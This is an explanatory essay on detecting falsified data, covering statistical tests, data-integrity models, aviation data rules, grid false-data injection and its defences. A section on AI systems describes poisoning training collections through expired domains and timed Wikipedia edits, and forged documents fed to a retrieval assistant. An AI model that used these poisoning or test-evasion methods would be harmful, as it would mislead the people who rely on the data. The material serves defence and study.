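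Fisher measured the fit with the chi-square statistic, the same kind of sum that the grid's residual test uses. For the number of comparisons he made, unaltered data should give a total of about 84, but Mendel's gave 41.6. Fisher calculated that chance would produce such a close fit only about 7 times in 100,000.

Some of Mendel's results even fitted a prediction that was slightly wrong. To find out how many plants with a dominant trait also carried the recessive one, he grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the parent as a carrier if any of them showed the recessive trait. Each offspring of a carrier has a three-quarters chance of showing the dominant trait, so all ten do so with a probability of (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%. Mendel should therefore have missed 5.6% of the carriers. In theory, 400 of his 600 plants were carriers, so he should have identified about 378, but he reported 399.

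Fisher suspected that an assistant had adjusted the counts to match what Mendel expected. Other scholars have suggested that Mendel classified doubtful seeds in favour of his theory, or repeated experiments whose results looked wrong. Any of these would improve the fit, so the statistic can't show who was responsible or whether anyone meant to deceive. An improbably good fit is evidence that something interfered with the data, but it doesn't refute the conclusion drawn from them, which in Mendel's case was correct.

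### First digits, last digits and duplicates

Other tests look for patterns in the digits of the numbers. Benford's law says that in many collections of figures, the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, the first digit is 1 about 30.1% of the time, but 9 only 4.6% of the time. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to rise from 1 to 2, but only 1.1 years to rise from 9 to 10, so it spends much more time with 1 as its first digit. A person inventing figures may not know this and may use the digits too evenly.

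The law works best for figures that range over several powers of ten, with no built-in minimum or maximum. Town populations and the sums in a large company's accounts often qualify. People's heights don't, and neither do account numbers, because a clerk or computer assigns them. The test would have worked poorly on Equity Funding's premiums, because its packages had a minimum premium of $300 a year. If many customers chose the minimum, far more than the predicted 12.5% of genuine premiums would begin with 3.

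The number of figures also matters. In 100 honest figures, the share beginning with 1 has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a share of 36% could easily occur by chance. In 10,000, the standard error is only 0.46 points, and 36% would need an explanation, though it could still be an innocent one, since few collections follow the law exactly.

A falsifier can also pass the test without knowing about it. If a set of figures follows Benford's law, it still does after every figure is multiplied by the same constant. An official who added 5% to every farm's reported harvest would leave the shares of first digits almost unchanged.

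The last digits can also be a sign of fabrication. When people measure a quantity much more finely than it varies, each last digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. Among 1,000 genuine readings, about 100 should end in 7, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If 150 do, the excess is more than five standard deviations. Someone may have invented readings ending in 7 because they seemed random, but a worn instrument or a habit of rounding could also favour certain digits.

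Duplicates are often the simplest trace of fabrication, as the repeated account numbers at Equity Funding show. Falsifiers who run short of material copy existing records because that takes less work than inventing new ones. A falsifier with a computer can easily vary the copies, so the absence of duplicates is weak evidence that the records are genuine.

### Neural networks that leave out the noise

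Generated data can be too regular even when their digits look normal and no two records match. Liu and colleagues show this in an October 2026 preprint on power-grid readings produced by neural networks. Their falsifier has old readings from the grid but doesn't know its wiring or the properties of its lines. A neural network learns from the old readings, and the falsifier replaces new readings with the network's output before they reach the control centre.

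The researchers tested three kinds of network. The first receives some of the readings and fills in the rest. The second, an autoencoder, compresses a complete set of readings into a very short code and then rebuilds the set from it. The third combines an autoencoder with another network that learns to create new codes, which the autoencoder turns into readings.

All three learn to rebuild readings by reducing the squared error, the square of the difference between the network's output and the real reading, so their output lacks the random noise of real readings. Suppose a line carries 100 megawatts and its meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. A network that always outputs 100 has an average squared error of 1. If it added an independent random error of the same size, its average squared error would rise to 2, because the variances of independent errors add. Training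 therefore favors the smoother output.

More generally, the answer with the lowest average squared error is the average of all the readings possible given the network's input. The network can learn how the flows depend on one another, but it can't predict a meter's random error from information that doesn't contain it. The network that fills in missing readings never receives those meters' errors. The autoencoder does, but its code is too short to hold them all, so it tends to discard them. Liu and colleagues call this a tendency because a badly trained network makes its own mistakes, which can replace the lost noise.

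The missing noise is hard to see in the readings themselves. If the flow on a line varies over the day with a standard deviation of 30 megawatts, its variance is 900. Meter noise raises this to 901, so leaving it out changes the total variance by about 0.1%. The residual excludes most of the variation that comes from real changes in the grid, so it consists mainly of noise.

The usual test flags only residuals that are too large. The researchers also set a lower limit. They found the range that contained the middle 95% of the test statistic's values for genuine readings, and raised an alarm for anything outside it.

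| Grid | Type of network | Median statistic for honest readings | Median for generated readings | Caught by the usual test | Caught by the two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | Fills in missing readings | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14 nodes | Autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14 nodes | Creates new codes | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118 nodes | Fills in missing readings | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
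| 118 nodes | Autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| 118 nodes | Creates new codes | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The second limit caught most of the generated data with almost no increase in false alarms. Both tests wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine readings.

On the same residuals, one standard outlier detector caught at most 0.5% of the attacks and two others caught at most 6%. These detectors flag data far from the normal pattern, but the generated residuals lie too close to its centre.

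A falsifier might stop the training early, while the network still makes enough mistakes to replace the missing noise. Liu and colleagues examined this for two of the networks on the smaller grid. The two-sided test was weakest partway through training, when it caught 61% of the autoencoder's attacks and 66% of the other network's. At that stage, the usual test still caught 18% and 37%, respectively. By the time the usual test was almost useless, the two-sided test caught at least 73%.

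Detection also depends on how the meter errors are distributed. In trials with the autoencoder, the two-sided test caught at least 98% of attacks when the errors followed a normal distribution, but between 70% and 88% when they followed other distributions or were correlated across meters. A classifier trained on 100 honest and 100 generated residuals caught about 99% in these harder cases, but it raised more false alarms, and an operator would need examples of the attack to train it.

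All of this comes from simulations, and the preprint hasn't yet been peer reviewed. More importantly, the researchers left out falsifiers who adapt to the test, and plan to study them later. An obvious way to adapt is to add random errors to the network's output. The falsifier would have to match the size of each meter's errors and any relation between different meters' errors, but could try to estimate both from old readings.

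The original grid attack doesn't need this step, because it alters real readings and so keeps their meter noise, which lets it pass a two-sided test as easily as a one-sided one. The same is true of a farm that weighs its cotton honestly and then adds 5% to every figure, because the false harvests still rise and fall with the weather.

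## How planning systems secure the path of their data

Falsified figures can pass statistical tests, so organisations also control who may enter or change a record and protect it on its way to the system that uses it. Computer scientists worked out the main principles in the 1970s and 1980s. Aviation applies similar ones to the runway lengths and obstacle heights that flight-planning systems rely on.

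### Biba's integrity levels

Early military research on computer security was mostly about secrecy, meaning who may read a file. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, is about who may change a file. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, but the military's logistics programs depend on its accuracy in a national emergency. Everybody should be able to read it but almost nobody to change it, and a single secrecy level can't enforce both rules.

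Biba gives every file an integrity level based on how much damage its sabotage could do, and every program a level based on how far its user can be trusted. His strict integrity policy lets a program read only files at its own level or higher, and change only files at its own level or lower. So if a program reads one file and writes to another,

level of file written ≤ level of program ≤ level of file read

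The same holds for every later program that passes the data on, so however long the chain is, data can't end up in a file with a higher level than the one they came from.

In a warehouse, the stock record and the ordering program might have a high level and incoming emails a low one. The ordering program then can't read any email about a delivery, whether forged or genuine. MITRE concedes that the policy stops a program from reading many files, and describes two looser versions. In one, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted file it has read. An ordering program that opened a single email could no longer update the stock record until somebody restarted it. The other restricts only writing, so each program must again use plausibility checks on what it reads.

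People assign the levels, and Biba says the policy works only as far as they do so properly. He bases a person's level on their security clearance, reasoning in a footnote that someone trusted to keep secrets is unlikely to make malicious changes. But the Uzbek officials who inflated the cotton harvest held some of the most trusted posts in their republic. If a trusted warehouse manager enters a false figure, the policy even protects it, because a temporary worker who counts the crates correctly isn't allowed to overwrite it.

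### Clark and Wilson's procedures and stock counts

In Clark and Wilson's 1987 model, which they based on bookkeeping, a certified procedure examines data from outside the system and either converts them into trusted data or rejects them. Users can change trusted data only through certified procedures, each of which logs enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

If the data are valid at the start and every procedure turns valid data into valid data, they stay valid after any number of changes. The model requires a separate verification procedure to establish that the data are valid at the start. In the proceedings of a workshop on the model, published by the American standards institute NIST, Clark and Wilson remark that a system could also start out empty, since an empty database contains nothing false. They still want regular verification, because in practice nobody should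 trust the procedures completely.

Suppose a warehouse holds 500 crates on Monday, then receives 120 and ships 90. To verify the record, staff check that it shows 500 + 120 − 90 = 530 crates, then count those in the storeroom. The workshop's participants thought that a record becomes more doubtful the longer it goes without being verified. They suggested stamping it with the date of its last check and reporting any missed checks.

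A count won't catch every theft. If a clerk steals 50 crates from a stock of 530, the count finds 480 and the record still shows 530. But if the clerk also enters a fake outgoing shipment of 50, the record drops to 480 and matches the count. The model therefore requires separation of duties, so that nobody can do serious damage without an accomplice. *Commercial Security* gives the rule that no one person should both enter new stock and check stock out. Other common rules separate the people who handle goods from those who keep the records, and the person who starts a transaction from the one who approves it.

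How well this works also depends on what the second person does. The NIST proceedings describe separation as weak when two people do exactly the same task, and as much stronger when they reach the same result by different methods. Two typists who copy the same delivery note will catch each other's typing errors, but both will enter a false quantity if the note contains one. A colleague who counts the delivered crates would notice the false quantity.

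Keeping two sources formally separate also doesn't help when the same people control both. Equity Funding and its insurance subsidiary kept separate books, but the books agreed because the people committing the fraud wrote both.

### From the survey to the flight plan

A runway's length passes through several organisations before an airline uses it. A surveyor measures the runway, and the airport sends the result to the national aeronautical information service, which publishes it. Data companies compile the published values into databases. A flight-planning system then uses the length to calculate how heavy an aircraft may be at take-off.

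The UN aviation agency, ICAO, sorts such data into three integrity classes according to how likely a corrupted value is to put an aircraft in serious danger. The probability is very low for routine data, low for essential data and high for critical data, which include the length available for take-off. The consolidated European rules in EUR-Lex (2026) set stricter duties for each class:

- **Routine data.** Organisations must have procedures that avoid corruption during processing.
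- **Essential data.** Corruption must not occur at any stage, and organisations must add further safeguards where the design of the whole system calls for them.
- **Critical data.** Organisations must also analyse the whole system for possible faults and fully mitigate their effects on the data.

Some duties apply to all three classes. A second person must independently verify anything that staff enter by hand. Recipients must be able to confirm that the data came from an authorised source, and each organisation must record who did what to the data and when. Data in transmission or storage also need digital error detection.

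### The cyclic redundancy check

A common method of error detection is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the data as one long binary number and divides it by a fixed number, called the generator. The division uses simplified arithmetic in which subtracting one digit from another gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The sender attaches the remainder to the data, and the recipient repeats the division to check whether the remainder is the same.

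Suppose the data are 1101 and the generator is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to make room for the remainder, then repeatedly lines the generator up with the leftmost 1 and subtracts:

1101000 → 0110000 → 0011100 → 0001010 → 0000001

The remainder is the last three digits, 001. If interference changes the data to 1111, the recipient calculates a remainder of 111, which doesn't match.

Aviation often uses a version called CRC32Q, whose remainder has 32 binary digits. It detects every change confined to 32 consecutive digits and misses a random change across a longer stretch only about once in 4.3 billion cases. An earlier EU regulation, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 73/2010* (2010), required several CRC values for data too large for one to protect adequately. When drafting the newer rules, EASA chose not to make CRC32Q compulsory because other methods can also protect data. CRC32Q remains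 in use, for example in the *Data validation tool* offered by LGS, Latvia's air navigation service.

A CRC protects data against accidental changes but not deliberate ones, because anyone can look up the generator and compute a new remainder. A falsifier who changes 1101 to 1111 can also replace the remainder 001 with 111, and the recipient's check will still pass.

### A wrong value from the survey

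Suppose a runway has 2,450 metres available for take-off, but the surveyor reports 2,540, having swapped two digits by mistake or on purpose. The sender calculates the CRC from 2,540, so it matches at every later stage. The clerk who types the value into a database and the colleague who checks the entry both compare it with the survey report, and it matches. The report did come from the authorised surveyor, and the record of who handled the data is complete and accurate. The airline's flight-planning system receives exactly what the surveyor sent, and so calculates take-offs using 90 metres more runway than is available.

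The length is only 3.7% too high, and plenty of runways are 2,540 metres long, so it would probably pass a range check. The NIST proceedings explain why the later checks miss the error too. Each check has a limited scope, which the workshop called its reality domain. Checking a data-entry operator's work confirms that the operator typed the data correctly, but not that the data was correct when the operator received it.

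EUR-Lex requires organisations that calculate new values from existing data to verify and validate those data first, unless an authoritative source provided them. This exception is reasonable when the source is accurate, but it removes a check that might have caught the surveyor's error.

A new survey could show that the runway is shorter than the published figure. *Index to data origination related requirements*, a comparison by the Czech air navigation service ŘLP ČR, shows that the 2010 regulation required yearly monitoring of critical and essential data, with a new survey where applicable. The corresponding current provision requires providers to monitor their data and report necessary changes, but sets no interval.

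### Standards and adoption

Most companies that process aeronautical data follow an industry standard called DO-200B in the United States and ED-76A in Europe. According to AFuzion, a training company, the standard requires checks from when a company receives data until it passes the data on, and focuses more on proving data quality than on following prescribed steps. It also added requirements on data security and quality management that the previous version, DO-200A, lacked. A survey error would normally enter the data before the first of these checks, but AFuzion advises companies to ask whether their methods could pass on an error already in the input.

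The standard now has a successor, which EUROCAE's *ED-76B* describes as an update that reflects experience in industry and among regulators. AFuzion says that the American equivalent, DO-200C, adds another assurance level and makes the validation guidelines more flexible.

Regulators have some power to make companies adopt newer standards. Under *AC 20-153B*, the FAA stopped accepting DO-200A for most new approvals, after a transition of up to 36 months for some applicants. Similar duties exist outside Europe and the United States. In Tanzania, TCAA's *Aeronautical Data Quality Requirements* (2025) requires airport operators to protect the integrity of their data "from survey or origin up to the next intended user".

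There is less evidence on whether these measures have made the data more accurate. The European Commission (2010) found that aeronautical data did not always meet accuracy and integrity requirements, and said paper-based manual work created many opportunities for error. The European Commission (2020) later replaced the 2010 regulation with more detailed provisions.

Authorities now have to label data that don't meet quality requirements. Avinor, Norway's airport operator, publishes a spreadsheet of such data in *Data quality requirements*. The spreadsheet also includes values published before the rules took effect. EUROCONTROL's *Data Quality, a major objective in EAD* describes a similar flag in the shared European database and says that the database's quality depends directly on the quality of each provider's data. These labels help users see known weaknesses, but a false value goes unlabelled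 if the provider believes, or claims, that it is good.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature can detect deliberate changes, which a CRC can't. The signer first calculates a number from the data, called a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The signer then combines the hash with a private key that only the signer has, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key.

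The RSA method shows how this works. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the runway data is 4. The signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the data, the hash would no longer be 4 and wouldn't match the signature. A forger could easily work out the private key in this example, but real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and no ordinary computer could find the private key in a reasonable time.

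A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the data and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the data are true or still current. If an airport shortens its runway, the signature on the old length remains valid, so the data also need an expiry date.

| Measure | Accidental change | Deliberate change on the way | Counterfeit from an impostor | False value from the genuine source |
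|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | almost always detected | missed if the falsifier recalculates the CRC | missed | missed |
| Digital signature | detected | detected | detected, unless the impostor has the private key | missed |
| Separation of duties | sometimes detected | detected if the second person sees the original | detected if the second person contacts the source | detected if the second person has separate evidence and isn't an accomplice |
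| Stock count or new survey | detected if the value is now wrong | detected if the value is now wrong | detected if the value is now wrong | detected if the value is now wrong |

If a source falsifies data before signing it, the signatures are still valid. Surgisphere could have signed all 96,032 of its patient records without making any of them more credible. Signatures do make it harder for a source to deny having issued the data, which may deter some falsifiers. They also expose a source that sends different values to different recipients, as the traitorous commander does, but not one that sends everyone the same false value.

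A falsifier can also deceive an honest instrument before it signs. If a thermometer with a built-in private key hangs in a tank at 20 degrees and someone holds a heater next to it, the thermometer will sign a reading of 35. A navigation receiver that signs its own position will sign a spoofed one just as readily. (Galileo's signal authentication protects an earlier link, between the satellite and the receiver, but not against a delayed rebroadcast.)

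### Data lineage and content credentials

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and what people calculated from it. The metadata that European rules require for aeronautical data are a simple form of lineage. To make the record hard to rewrite, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who changes or deletes an old entry then has to recalculate all the later ones, which will no longer match copies that others hold. The NIST workshop recommended several independent logs for a similar reason.

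Biba described something close to lineage in 1977. In one variant of his model, a program may read and write anything, but every file carries a mark showing the lowest integrity level of any data that could have influenced it. The mark doesn't block anything, but it lets a later user see that the stock record may contain something from an unverified email.

Lineage is most useful once someone has discovered an error. If a new survey finds that a runway is 2,450 metres long, not 2,540 as recorded, the airline can use the lineage to find every flight plan based on the wrong figure. Lineage can also show that apparently separate reports came from the same source. But it records only what someone entered, so a person who falsifies a reading can also invent a surveyor and a date for it, unless someone outside that person's control keeps that part of the record.

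Content credentials apply signatures and lineage to photographs, videos and other files. They follow C2PA, an open standard from a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement of how the file was made, such as which device took a picture and how it was edited, along with a hash that ties the statement to the file. A viewer can then detect later changes. Missing credentials prove little, because many devices don't create them and many websites remove them.

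A misleading picture can also have valid credentials. For example, a camera can truthfully sign the time at which it photographed a computer screen, even if the image on the screen is false. In 2025, a photographer found that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign an image that came from elsewhere. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. This stopped people from relying on the camera's signatures, including those on genuine pictures signed with the same certificates.

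### Guidance for AI systems

Official advice on AI data recommends the same tools. In May 2025, the American agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, an information sheet on the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems. It advises organisations to obtain data from reliable sources, track their provenance, use hashes to detect changes and sign approved revisions. It also discusses content credentials, access controls and regular risk assessments.

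Hashes would stop the attack on web-scale image collections in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures there. If the curators recorded each picture's hash when they listed it, a developer who downloads a replacement will find that its hash doesn't match. But a harmless change, such as compressing the picture, also changes the hash, so the developer loses some good data.

The information sheet also describes an attack that hashes can't stop. Some training collections use periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. Someone who knows roughly when the next copy will be made can insert a false statement just beforehand. Even if an editor removes it an hour later, the copy still contains it, and developers who check the copy's hash will find that it matches. Preventing this requires a safeguard before the copy becomes final, such as a delay that gives editors time to correct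 the page.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025 edition) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they happen. It covers both poisoned training data and outside material that misleads a model when it answers a question. It also reviews defences, including filtering training data, and their limitations. Neither publication is binding, and neither measures how many organisations follow its advice or how many attacks doing so has prevented.

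Signatures might help most with documents that a language model looks up, because a simple retriever doesn't check who wrote them. A flight-planning assistant that accepted only runway notices signed by the airport would exclude a stranger's forgery, even if its wording closely matched the question. It would also exclude an accurate warning from a pilot or a local newspaper, much as Biba's strict policy kept genuine delivery emails from the ordering program. If someone at the airport signed a false notice, the assistant would accept it and might have excluded every document that contradicted it.

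## Independent measurement and active tests

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack on North America. A test scenario had entered the live warning system by mistake, and staff had to judge a complete set of false data within minutes.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The staff couldn't immediately recognise the display as false, so they began the procedures for a real attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that the same information appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was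 not aboard.

Officers discovered the error by checking reports from the sensors themselves. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working and had found none. The early-warning satellites were also working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officials noticed such discrepancies within about a minute and ruled out an attack in under six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

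In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain why this comparison was possible. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, whereas radars track the missile itself, so one natural cause is unlikely to mislead both. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four major command posts. Officers outside NORAD had one display based on this direct data and another supplied by NORAD. The scenario had entered NORAD's computers, so it affected only the display NORAD supplied.

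A faulty chip caused another false alarm in June 1980 by putting the digit 2 in messages that should have contained zeros. Officers again saw that the sensors had detected nothing. They also saw that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts, so a consistency check could have caught the error. Comparing the data with the sensors matters more when the data come from a test scenario, because the scenario is meant to resemble an attack.

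A falsifier would have had to control the direct links as well as NORAD's computers to deceive the officers. Agreement between sources can be stronger evidence when they are separately controlled, because one falsifier is less likely to control them all.

False alarms were common at the lowest level, because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to other sources of heat. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless events and 78 about possible threats. The rare larger alarms were more dangerous. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that a separate test facility, built to keep test data out of the live system, cost $16 million.

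Brown concluded that the safeguards had worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the outcome might have been worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A real test launch could have partly confirmed the false display. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers would recognise a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Their question suggests that a falsifier could also cause false alarms repeatedly until staff stopped trusting the system.

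### Protected meters

A grid operator can create a separately secured source by protecting some of its meters, for instance with guarded enclosures and encrypted links. The falsification a = Hc passes the residual test because it changes the full set of readings as a real change in the grid's state would. A falsifier who can't alter the protected meters has to choose c so that Hc is zero at each of them.

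Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting a suitable set of as many meters as there are unknown angles is both necessary and sufficient to detect every attack of this form. The proof is short. Let Hₚ contain the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. The falsifier needs a list of errors c for which

Hₚc = 0

If the operator can calculate all n angles from the protected meters alone, the only solution is c = 0, which means no attack. With fewer than n protected meters, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists.

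The three-node grid has two unknown angles, x1 and x2. Its second and third meters measure these directly, so protecting those two meters is enough. The falsifier can then change only the first reading, which breaks the rule that the first and third readings add up to the second. If only the third meter is protected, the original attack on the first two readings still works.

Which meters are protected matters as well as how many. In the linear model, meters at opposite ends of a line measure the same flow, so protecting the second adds nothing. One suitable set to protect is the flow meters on lines that link every node to the reference node without forming a loop.

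Protecting every angle in the 300-bus system requires securing at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, or 27%. The 118-bus system needs at least 117 of its 490. An operator who can't secure that many can protect just the most important angles, and *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* gives a method for finding the fewest meters needed. To protect the angle at one node, for example, it is enough to secure a flow meter on each line along one route from the reference node to that node.

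A minimal set of protected meters has no spare readings, so the readings can't be checked against one another. If a falsifier controls the first meter in the three-node grid and gets past the protection on the second, that attack works again. The test also still tolerates ordinary errors, so small false changes to the other meters' readings can pass.

Protecting meters doesn't change how often the residual test raises a false alarm, but it makes alarms easier to handle because the operator can rely on the protected readings while staff investigate the others.

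### Moving target defence

Operators can also change the grid so that a falsifier's knowledge of it goes out of date, which is called a moving target defence. Some power lines carry devices that adjust their reactance, which operators normally use to steer power flows. They can also use these devices to make changes the falsifier doesn't know about. False data calculated from the old reactances may no longer fit the changed grid, as happened in the three-node grid when one line's reactance fell by half.

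The operator has to change the right lines. Suppose the falsifier in that grid wants to raise x1 and x2 by 0.3 each. The difference between them stays the same, so the flow from node 1 to node 2 shouldn't change, whatever that line's reactance is. The falsifier therefore adds 0.3 to only the second and third readings, and the false data pass the test before and after the operator changes that reactance.

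*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes a program that proposes five different combinations of line settings for each operating condition. Xiao and Weng tested it on a simulated 118-bus grid with adjustable devices on about a fifth of the lines. The residual test caught 98.5% of attacks based on the old reactances, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Changing the power flows raised generating costs by an average of $1,700 an hour, or about $15 million a year if the defence ran continuously. With an earlier method that calculates a single combination, the test caught 95.7% of attacks and the added cost was $5,300 an hour.

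These simulated attacks altered the state across the whole grid, so the detection rate might be lower against an attacker who targets an area where no line changes. The program's proposals also need screening, because about 6% had no workable power flow.

A patient falsifier can also learn the new settings. Xiao and Weng simulated one who recorded readings while the defence was running and trained a neural network on them to produce consistent false data. Detection fell as the falsifier collected more readings, and it fell fastest with the single-combination method, which chose similar settings whenever conditions were similar. Choosing at random among the five proposals kept detection highest. They have not yet tested falsifiers who recognise recurring settings and learn from them.

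A 5% false-alarm rate would be a burden. If the operator ran the test every minute, honest data would cause about 72 alarms a day. The operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but a real attack would then last longer.

In *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), a computer collects readings from a power grid's sensors and shuffles their labels before sending them to the control centre, which restores the correct order. An attacker who intercepts the data and tries to alter sensor 7's reading will probably alter another sensor's instead, which makes the false data inconsistent. In a simulated 14-bus grid, 31% of attacks reached their targets undetected without shuffling, compared with 0.9% when every label was shuffled.

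The control centre can restore the shuffled sensor labels with a secret key, but a falsifier could steal the key. With a stolen key and a fifth of the labels shuffled, 46% of attacks succeeded undetected, more than with no defence. Haider and colleagues therefore restore some labels by matching readings to the values predicted for each sensor. A falsifier could try the same matching, but the researchers assume this would take too long because new readings arrive every 17 to 33 milliseconds. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the sensors themselves.

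An attacker trained to adapt to the defence reached its targets undetected in fewer than 2.6% of its attacks, but the error in the restored readings at the targeted sensors rose to as much as 2.6 times its level under ordinary attacks. Detecting an attack therefore didn't ensure that the operator could recover the true values. In a hardware test with one physical sensor and 18 simulated ones, the detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session.

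### Dynamic watermarking

A moving target defence works against false data calculated from a model of the system. Dynamic watermarking is designed to detect replayed sensor recordings, which an attacker can use without such a model. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes a controller that adds a small random signal to its commands. The signal slightly disturbs the machinery, so genuine sensor readings show its effect. The controller knows which signal it sent and can check whether the readings respond to it.

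Suppose a controller tosses a virtual coin every second. If it lands heads, the controller speeds up a pump enough to raise the flow 1 litre per minute above its expected value, and if it lands tails, it lowers the flow by the same amount. Other fluctuations have a standard deviation of 5 litres per minute, so nobody could see the effect in a single reading.

The controller can find it by taking each reading's difference from the expected flow, reversing the sign if the toss was tails, and averaging the results. With genuine readings, the average should be about 1. After 400 readings, or just under seven minutes, its standard error is 0.25.

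A replayed recording contains the response to old coin tosses. These match the new tosses only about half the time, so the positive and negative results cancel out and the average is close to 0. If the controller raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.5, it catches about 97% of replays. A looped recording like the one Stuxnet used would also fail this test, unless the malware could read the random signal.

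The disturbance makes the machinery run less efficiently. Doubling it would cut the readings needed from 400 to about 100 but quadruple the variance the test adds to the flow. Mo and colleagues therefore design the signal to give the best detection for a given loss of performance.

Reducing false alarms requires a similar compromise. The seven-minute test wrongly flags about 2.3% of genuine batches, or about five a day. Using 1,600 readings per test would reduce this to less than one a year, but each test would take 27 minutes. That may be too long if the pressure in a machine is rising.

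A falsifier who can read the random signal and predict the machinery's response can pass the test by adding that response to the false readings. Someone who adds a constant 10 litres per minute to the live readings doesn't need to know the signal, because the readings still rise and fall with it and pass the test. The test shows that readings respond to current commands, but other checks are needed to establish that their level is right.

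### Random inspection

An operator can't send a test signal to an insurance policy or a crate of goods, but an inspector can go and see whether it exists. Checking a random sample is often enough to find out whether a large set of records contains many phantoms. If a share f of the records is false and an inspector checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one phantom is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

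If 2% of the records are phantoms, each check has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that all 150 checks miss them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly affects these odds as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of phantom records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
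|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

This calculation fails if the source of the records influences the sample. A source that picks the records itself can leave out every phantom, so even a large sample would find none. With advance notice, the source could also prepare convincing evidence for some phantoms. If it did so for half of them, the share of records that checks could expose as phantoms would fall from 2% to 1%, and 150 checks would find one only 78% of the time.

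A source can tamper with a sample even when the inspector chooses it, as happened at Equity Funding. The source should therefore hand over a complete list of its records before the inspector draws the sample. The inspector should then keep the sample secret and contact the customers or visit the warehouses directly. If the source could move the same crates between warehouses to hide missing stock, inspectors need to visit the warehouses at the same time. Even then, the source can bribe the inspectors.

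Genuine records also fail checks sometimes, for instance when a customer has moved. If this happens to 3% of them, 150 checks of an honest list produce 4.5 failures on average. If 2% of the list is phantoms, the average rises only to 7.4, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Inspectors therefore have to follow up each failure before they accuse anyone, which may take longer than the original checks.

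Checking for phantom farms also misses a small exaggeration in every record. If each of a thousand real farms overstates its harvest by 5%, an inspector who only checks whether the farm exists and grew cotton will find nothing wrong. Weighing the cotton again can reveal the exaggeration, but moisture or spillage might explain a 5% difference at a single farm.

The inspector can average the differences instead. Suppose honest differences between the two weights vary with a standard deviation of 10%. Over 150 randomly chosen farms, their average has a standard error of about 0.8%, so a 5% exaggeration would be about six standard errors. The cotton must still be in place, because nobody can reweigh each farm's harvest once a mill has mixed it with those of many others.

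### Night-time light and reported growth

Outsiders can't re-measure most of the transactions behind a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, but they can compare the reported total with something related that the government doesn't measure. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martinez used the light that American satellites recorded at night. Places usually become brighter as their economies grow, because people build and light more houses, roads and factories.

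Martinez compared changes in light with changes in reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation, rated as less free.

This pattern can be used to estimate exaggeration only if we assume that light and true growth are related in the same way everywhere. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% reported growth in free countries and 4.05% in the most authoritarian ones. Dividing 4.05 by 3 gives 1.35, so the authoritarian countries would be overstating their growth by 35%. Martinez's estimate for the most authoritarian governments is about this size, but it is an average and doesn't show which of them exaggerated or in which years.

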